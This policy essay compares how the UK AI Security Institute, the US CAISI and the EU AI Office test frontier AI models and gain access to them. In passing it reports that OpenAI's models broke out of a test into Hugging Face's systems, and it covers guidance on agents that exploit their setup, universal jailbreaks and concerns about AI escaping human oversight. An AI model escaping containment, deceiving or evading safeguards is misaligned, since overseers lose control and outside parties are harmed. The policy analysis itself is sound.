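According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. Early access leaves more time to fix problems, but the developer may later change the model or its safeguards, so the institute should ideally see the final version as well.

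The developer sees the findings, decides what to do about them and often summarises them in the safety document it publishes with the model. Narayan told the committee that the institute also shares its understanding with national security agencies and the NCSC, which use it to protect critical infrastructure. Ministers can therefore act on a finding even if the company ignores it.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether the institute tested a model quietly or never received it, because the institute does not always disclose its access. In January 2026 Narayan refused to say whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

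Parliament has also had difficulties with the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had questioned Narayan, complained to the institute's director that it had not confirmed a July request to meet MPs until September, when it offered a date in the parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A slow reply is a small failing, but the institute has good reason to avoid it because its influence depends on trust.

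Most of what is known about repairs comes from the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak. These cases are good evidence that a tester without powers can get faults corrected, but they don't show how often this happens, because the companies chose which repairs to describe.

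### The public record of access

The institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer. The public record covers far fewer. It consists of the institute's own publications, company documents, parliamentary exchanges and news reports, and these are the main cases:

| Model | When | What the public record shows |
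|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Autumn 2024 | Tested before release, jointly with the American institute |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Tested before release, jointly with the American institute |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Google DeepMind gave access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Tested while Anthropic was holding it back from general release |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Tested, but the institute could not verify that the final configuration was effective |
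| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Tested in a shortened period, with interim results |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not tested before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Tested before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Tested over four days before release |

The entries for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from Maynard, who used them to argue that the institute could not test these models fully. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations". Both may have been right, since an institute can test for every risk on its list and still lack the time to find the limits of what a model can do.

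Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access.

A likely explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first because "they're American companies".

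Britain negotiated, and on 12 October it announced that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

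The record is also uneven between companies. Narayan named three developers in July, and neither Meta nor xAI was among them. Under a voluntary system, the institute may know least about the companies least willing to cooperate.

### From test results to government policy

The adviser's influence depends on what ministers do with its findings, and in April 2026 they moved quickly. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, Narayan said the institute had found Mythos Preview more capable of cyberattacks than any other model it had evaluated, and finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury were due to discuss the threat the following week. In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to the country's business leaders dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals,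 and that AI models were becoming able to do some of that work. Companies that had never dealt with the institute could now use its findings to plan their defences.

The government announced a broader set of measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026):

- It would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.
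- It would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight.
- It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.
- The NCSC and the institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
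- It would support work on AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Only the pilots had produced results by then. The rest were mostly promises to examine something, and the government called the package "first steps". The package did give the institute a role in preparing for emergencies as well as in testing models. Narayan also urged companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but there was no penalty for doing so.

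The institute contributed a paper on technical best practice the same day. Narayan introduced it as an initial view of the areas where the government particularly wanted progress, and said the institute would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards. An adviser's standards are not binding, but companies can adopt them, and Parliament or foreign governments can later turn them into rules.

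The institute's most prominent advice so far is a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026 and signed by the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes the letter's main findings. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

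They stressed how unsure they were, but concluded that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains the second finding. According to the primer, AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce still more capable AI. Researchers would call this recursive self-improvement if the whole process ran without people.

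The institute is concerned that faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave testers, including its own, too little time to measure them or develop safeguards. Each generation of AI would also do more to shape the next. The institute does not treat this as inevitable, and it notes that progress could also slow down.

The institute can support the first finding with its own tests, in which its staff have got past the best-defended safeguards. The second finding depends much more on how companies work internally, which no test of a finished model can reveal. Cooperative companies let the institute see some of that work, which is perhaps the best argument for the voluntary approach.

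Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He also said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and set out principles for it that included human control. The letter was not the only reason for this, because Narayan had said in October that AI would be a central focus of that presidency. Its main effect was probably to give an existing policy urgency and scientific backing.

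### Japan's coordinating hub

A country can have a scientific adviser without building a large laboratory. Japan's government launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It set the institute up mainly to connect ministries, national research institutes and companies, with little research of its own to do. In September 2024 the institute published two guides that companies can apply to their own systems, one on evaluating AI safety and one on red-teaming.

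A hub costs much less than a laboratory, uses existing expertise elsewhere, and can stop a dozen ministries from giving companies conflicting advice. This may suit a country where most firms build products on other people's models. But a hub has few test results of its own to check a developer's claims against. If Narayan is right that companies open their models to the UK because its testers are unusually capable, companies also have less reason to show a hub an unreleased model.

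### Access that others can withdraw

The most serious objection to the British model is that a company or a foreign government can end access at any time. There had been a warning before Mythos 5.1. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The US government partly relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it within three weeks of issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

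Many people in Britain doubt that the country can rely on access to AI models. In July a Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). After the Mythos 5.1 release, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years was "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Others, including some MPs, want legal powers to compel testing.

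Defenders of the voluntary model can reply that a British statute would not have solved the problem. The orders in June and the request in September came from the US government, and a company facing conflicting demands from the British and US governments would probably obey the US. Diplomacy restored access within weeks. The institute also has something to offer in return. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

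This reply rebuts the claim that legislation would have prevented the American restrictions, but it does much less to show that the access is secure. Narayan himself called it a "very tenuous ability" in July, two months before the institute missed Mythos 5.1. Nor does the reply address the possibility that a company will choose not to take part without any pressure from its government. The reciprocal benefit may also shrink if the American government builds up its own testing and companies no longer need the British to find their faults.

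### Harms outside the security remit

Other critics accept the institute's methods but object to its priorities. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave his reasoning in *Letter AI Security Institute*, warning that serious risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AI Now, an American research group, criticised the change. It saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and argued that such systems carry significant risks of their own.

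Harm to individuals has continued in the meantime. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The Grok case may reflect which companies take part as much as what the institute looks for.

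Narayan had given the government's answer in February, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He said that equality and data protection law already apply to AI and that organisations using it remain accountable for discriminatory results. Regulators enforce those laws after release, while the institute studies models beforehand and shares what it learns with bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government had sought new powers to close gaps it had found, such as some chatbots falling outside the Online Safety Act.

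This division of labour makes some sense for discrimination. Whether a recruitment tool treats women unfairly depends on the employer's data, instructions and decisions, so a test of the underlying model before release would miss much of the problem. An existing regulator that can examine the tool in use is better placed to judge.

The sexualised images are a harder case, because testers can check before release whether a model will make them. Narayan told the human rights committee that most of the relevant law assesses compliance after release, when many people may already have been harmed. He also welcomed a shift in international discussion towards the risks people experience now. The institute's published work is still mostly about cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous systems, and the government has yet to explain who will test models for those everyday harms before release.

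## The case for placing testing with national security agencies

British ministers want their testers to be scientific advisers, whereas President Trump has put US security agencies in charge of measuring how well AI models can hack. The case for using security agencies starts from the view that cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are the gravest risks from AI. Much of the knowledge needed to test for them is secret, and a government also has to find out what its rivals' models can do.

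### What security agencies know

To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to check whether it can solve the practical problems that defeat amateurs, since a model that only repeats the basic chemistry in textbooks adds little. Governments classify much of what they know about those problems, so a scientist without a security clearance may not know which questions to ask, or may mistake a plausible answer for a correct one. Publishing a good set of questions would also be dangerous, because it would show attackers which steps to work on.

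Cyber testing also depends on knowledge that security agencies hold, though to a lesser degree. They know which attacks succeed against real government networks and which methods foreign states use, and a test built on that knowledge should predict damage better than one built from public puzzles. If a model discovers a serious flaw during a test, the agency can also have the flaw repaired quietly.

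Britain accepts much of this argument. Its government gave secret knowledge as one of two reasons for testing models, and its institute passes findings to the NCSC. The two countries differ more over who should lead. The argument covers only some of the harms that worry people, since testers don't need a security clearance to check whether a chatbot manipulates its users or makes sexualised images.

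### A civilian centre with security tasks

The American centre falls somewhere between a scientific adviser and a security agency. It belongs to NIST, a civilian body, and is supposed to be the main contact for companies that want the government to test their systems. But most of the tasks NIST lists for it concern national security or foreign competition. The list includes working on voluntary standards, running unclassified evaluations, checking foreign models for backdoors, assessing the state of international competition in AI, developing and running tests with the intelligence agencies, and promoting American dominance of international standards.

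The word "unclassified" appears to leave the most secret tests to other agencies. The centre's agreements with developers partly close that gap.

CAISI announced its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that these cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By the time of the May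 announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that are still unreleased.

These terms weaken the case for moving testing to a security agency. Companies already hand their models to a civilian office, which can bring in people with clearances when a test requires them. The centre has also reached an agreement with xAI, which was not among the three developers Narayan named as giving Britain access. It is harder to judge how much the agreements achieve, because NIST did not say what the companies changed after those 40 evaluations.

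The centre may also gain some influence through government purchasing, since a company can ignore advice more easily than the loss of a federal contract. NIST lists a memorandum under which it helps the General Services Administration, the government's buying agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

### What the centre found in Chinese models

The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, is a good example of what a government can learn about a rival's model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with three American ones. All the scores are percentages:

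| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
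| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. A minister who saw only the science and mathematics scores would conclude that China had caught up. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored just over half as much as the two American models on general release, and just over a third as much as Mythos Preview.

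The assessment also corrected the claim by the developer, Z.ai, that the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The centre agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written itself. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are worth the expense.

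The centre judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI measured the same four-month lag on its own narrow tasks. Because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where it had to build a working attack and was given no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

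The argument from secrecy seems strongest in biology. CAISI measured whether the models answered biology questions and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A short, correct answer about a pathogen is much more dangerous than a long, wrong one, and the people best able to tell them apart may need clearances. The government may have checked accuracy and kept the results secret, but readers cannot judge how dangerous the models are from the public scores alone.

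Little else in the assessment required secrets. The centre downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers and measured its abilities mostly with public tests. A government does need someone to assess rivals' open-weight models, but a civilian laboratory could do most of the work.

The centre can also work quickly. It and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the parameters. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in the range The Last Ones and finished it once in ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models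 did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The next Chinese model narrowed the gap in at least one respect. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it helps that the American centre's own assessment, published earlier, on 17 September, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

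### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gives the lead on cyber testing to three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

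1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
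5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order's fourth step count back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give banks and power companies a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait until December. This matters because Anthropic has released some of its strongest models to selected partners first. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply. A full month would be much longer than the four days the UK institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

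Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order adds that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new AI models. The NSA can label a model dangerous, but the order gives it no power to delay the model's release.

The order does more to connect testing with defence. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The best argument for involving security agencies is probably that they can get flaws repaired after a worrying test result, whereas a laboratory can only pass the result on.

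However, the order covers only cyber abilities and sets up no classified benchmark for biological or chemical weapons, where testers most need secret knowledge. It also gives civilian testers a small role. The agencies must consult the director of NIST about the framework, but NIST is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director consults on each designation. The order never mentions the centre.

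### The framework since August

A White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the agencies finished the framework on time. In early August the government was still discussing the next steps. Outsiders can see little of what has happened since, because the benchmark is classified and the order does not require the government to publish a list of covered models.

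Some indirect evidence suggests that the US government has been testing models early. In September, the White House asked to test new models before the UK institute did, which shows that it expected to go first. The request does not show whether the government ran the tests under the new framework or under the centre's existing agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also focuses mainly on the secrecy. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, no outside expert can notice. The article also notes that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so a company that is turned away cannot tell why. It proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

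Wrongly designating a model as covered does limited practical harm for now, because its developer receives a request for access but takes on no legal duty. Failing to designate a model that should be covered, without anyone noticing, worries me less than it would under a licensing system, but it could still matter.

The agencies could wrongly clear a dangerous model, and hospitals and utilities would then lose the early access meant to protect them. The NSA also has mixed interests, since it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at hacking may be useful to it.

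### Money, leadership and the White House

The civilian centre, meanwhile, still has only $10 million a year. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, evidently Chris Fall, who was new to the post when the centre announced its May agreements, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

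Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff reported informally to a White House office. This also worries critics, who fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

This record supports arguments both for and against moving testing to the security agencies. Supporters of the move can argue that a small office with no permanent director is a poor place for work this important, and that the NSA has the staff and secure buildings to do it properly. Those who favour an independent tester can argue that the centre's troubles came from political interference and a lack of money, and that a move to the NSA would fix neither. The case for an independent tester seems more persuasive on leadership, because a president can replace the head of the NSA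 too, but the case for the NSA is stronger on resources.

Others quoted in the story argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is a serious reply, because the centre sits inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and a warning could easily get lost before it reached the president. Trump has also shown more interest in the subject. He announced a task force in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

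Britain took a similar risk when it moved its institute to the Cabinet Office, but it did so through a formal, public reorganisation. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders cannot tell who is allowed to delay or change a finding. The extra money is also not assured.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad if taken literally, although Congress had begun asking in August why reports on certain AI systems had suddenly ceased. The centre published at least five documents between July and November:

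| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| October | Guidance on AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Advice for developers and testers |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Advice for testers |

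The most likely explanation is that the halt applied to findings about American models. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but all the models NIST names as subjects of assessments since 2025 are Chinese. There may also have been a shorter pause in all model assessments, since none appeared between late July and mid-September, when Congress was asking questions.

Some test results for American models are public. The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as comparisons. But these scores don't show what a model's weaknesses are or whether its developer fixed them.

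The difference is defensible, since American companies share unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can download GLM-5.2. Still, a government that publishes faults in its rivals' products but not in its own companies' products will have trouble persuading other countries that its tests are neutral. The centre's written task of promoting American technology abroad makes this harder.

The October guidance shows that security agencies can publish useful work when they choose to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's rules or security measures. It advises organisations to give agents only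 the access they need, to expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and to notify the government when something goes wrong. The Commerce Department did not name loss of control in the centre's 2025 mandate, but by late 2026 the centre and the NSA were working on it together.

### Bills to put the centre into law

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect. In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require NIST to establish the centre within 90 days. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The bill explicitly gives the director of NIST no new enforcement authority.

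The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, puts more weight on security. The centre would measure and reduce national security risks, evaluate both American and foreign competitors' systems, and work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies where appropriate. It would also analyse reports from licensed private auditors. The Commerce Secretary would have three months to appoint a director, which would fill the present vacancy but leave the choice with a political appointee.

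Neither approach guarantees more money, because Congress decides spending separately. The centre could have a firm legal basis and still be short of staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, according to ABC News. That is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests, though a competent federal tester might also suit OpenAI better than many different state rules.

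The Senate bill would also make it harder to combine civilian and secret testing. If a company voluntarily gave the centre material and marked it confidential, only the centre and that company could see it. Other agencies could receive information only after the centre had combined it and removed identifying details. Companies might share more on those terms, but the NSA could no longer use the centre's agreements to examine a particular company's confidential material. Experts from other agencies who now join the centre's tests might also have to stop.

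## The case for legal powers to demand access and stop a release

A company can refuse to show a new model to the British institute or the American centre, and can release the model even if they find serious faults. Supporters of legal powers want to end both freedoms. Most accept that voluntary testing has found weaknesses and got some of them fixed, but they think it works best with companies that were already careful.

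A developer already knows a lot about its model when it decides whether to invite outside testers. If its own tests went well and the launch is two months away, an outside test causes little disruption and earns some goodwill. If its own tests went badly, or a rival is about to launch, an outside test could cause delay and embarrassment. Outside testers are therefore least likely to get access to a model when it most needs testing. The British record offers some support for this argument. The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, and the minister did not name Meta or xAI among the developers that give it access. But pressure from Washington probably explains why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, and the reasons Meta and xAI were not named are not public.

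In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs asked the government which models the institute had been unable to access and whether any developer had refused to make requested changes. In January 2026, ministers were still declining to give a full list of what the institute could access.

The argument for a power to stop releases is that a test result protects nobody if no one has to act on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the institute had seen it carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations. That may have been the right decision, since the public version has extra filters, but OpenAI made it alone and had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

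### The gaps the Commons committee found

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, sets out the fullest British version of this case. The committee questioned Narayan in July, before it changed its name. Seven of its eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party.

The committee called the institute's work invaluable and said its voluntary cooperation with companies should be protected and strengthened. But it also concluded that cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public testers and a company disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, five of which directly concern what a tester or regulator could do.

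The UK institute has no statutory right of access, and to create one, Parliament would have to decide what developers must hand over. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that the law would need to specify whether testing covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. This matters because a model that can only answer questions cannot break into anything by itself. The law would also have to deal with changes a company makes after the test.

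The committee also found that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. Outside evaluators exist, but a company can control what they publish. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange with the Prime Minister on 30 November, in which Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect trade secrets or security, but readers can't tell which ones do. A public verifier could check this if it had a legal right to the full text.

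A third gap is what companies do with a model before release, including how they train it, contain it and use it internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. This may be the most important of the five gaps. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, and a power that applies only at release would not cover this work. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

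OpenAI chose to disclose that incident, and no British law specifically requires AI developers to report such events. Before a hearing in October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of possible questions for four developers in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The list included whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control may be failing. Most of these are warning signs that can appear before anyone is hurt, so a duty to report only actual harm would not cover them. But a duty this broad could overwhelm a small regulator with trivial reports.

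The last of the five powers is to restrict or halt a release. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so Britain could forbid them to sell a model to British customers but could not stop a criminal abroad from using it to attack a British hospital. A ban would achieve almost nothing if the developer published the model's parameters overseas. The power would work better as leverage, because a developer that wants British customers has a reason to fix a fault. How much leverage Britain had would depend on how much the company valued the British market and whether it would rather launch late there than change the product.

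The other gaps include missing definitions of acceptable risk, weak safeguards for open-weight releases and poor protection for whistleblowers. The committee did not think a single law could close all ten. It suggested that Britain may need targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

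The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of these ideas. A targeted rule requires a developer to run a particular test, which the developer can pass while ignoring a danger that the rule's drafters did not foresee. A general duty would make the developer look for such dangers itself. But the duty would also be vaguer, and companies and courts might spend years arguing over how much prevention is enough.

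### Labour's promised bill and the government's answer

The UK's Labour government planned to create some of these powers. The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. ControlAI, a campaign group, recalls that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. But Keir Starmer's government did not pass such a law. A 2025 Guardian headline gave one reason for the delay: *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*.

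Andy Burnham's government has kept its options open but has not revived the plan. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

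Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners, not a ban. Narayan's argument also misses the point about access, because people in Britain use models built elsewhere, and the proposed powers would apply to those even if nobody can build a frontier model in Britain.

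The government's formal reply to the committee is due in January under the usual two-month convention. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he called for international agreement on four principles. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
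- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles match gaps the committee had identified. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies, but he asked developers to cooperate and did not say he would compel them. Khan (2026) objected the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

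Ministers have been quicker to offer money than powers to demand access or stop a release. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers also plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks on essential services, data centres and IT providers to be reported within 24 hours. As the Prime Minister's Office describes it, this duty falls mainly on the organisations under attack, so a developer whose agent nearly escaped from a test might not have to report it.

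Burnham had a good argument for moving faster. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may partly reflect organisations getting better at recognising AI's part in attacks. A power over unreleased models would not have stopped attackers who were using models already available, but it might still help with the next generation.

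### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has several of the powers that the committee found missing in Britain. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. All developers covered by these rules must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also keep technical documentation.

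The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

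The AI Office is part of the Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The powers let the Office increase pressure gradually:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed.
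4. It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation.

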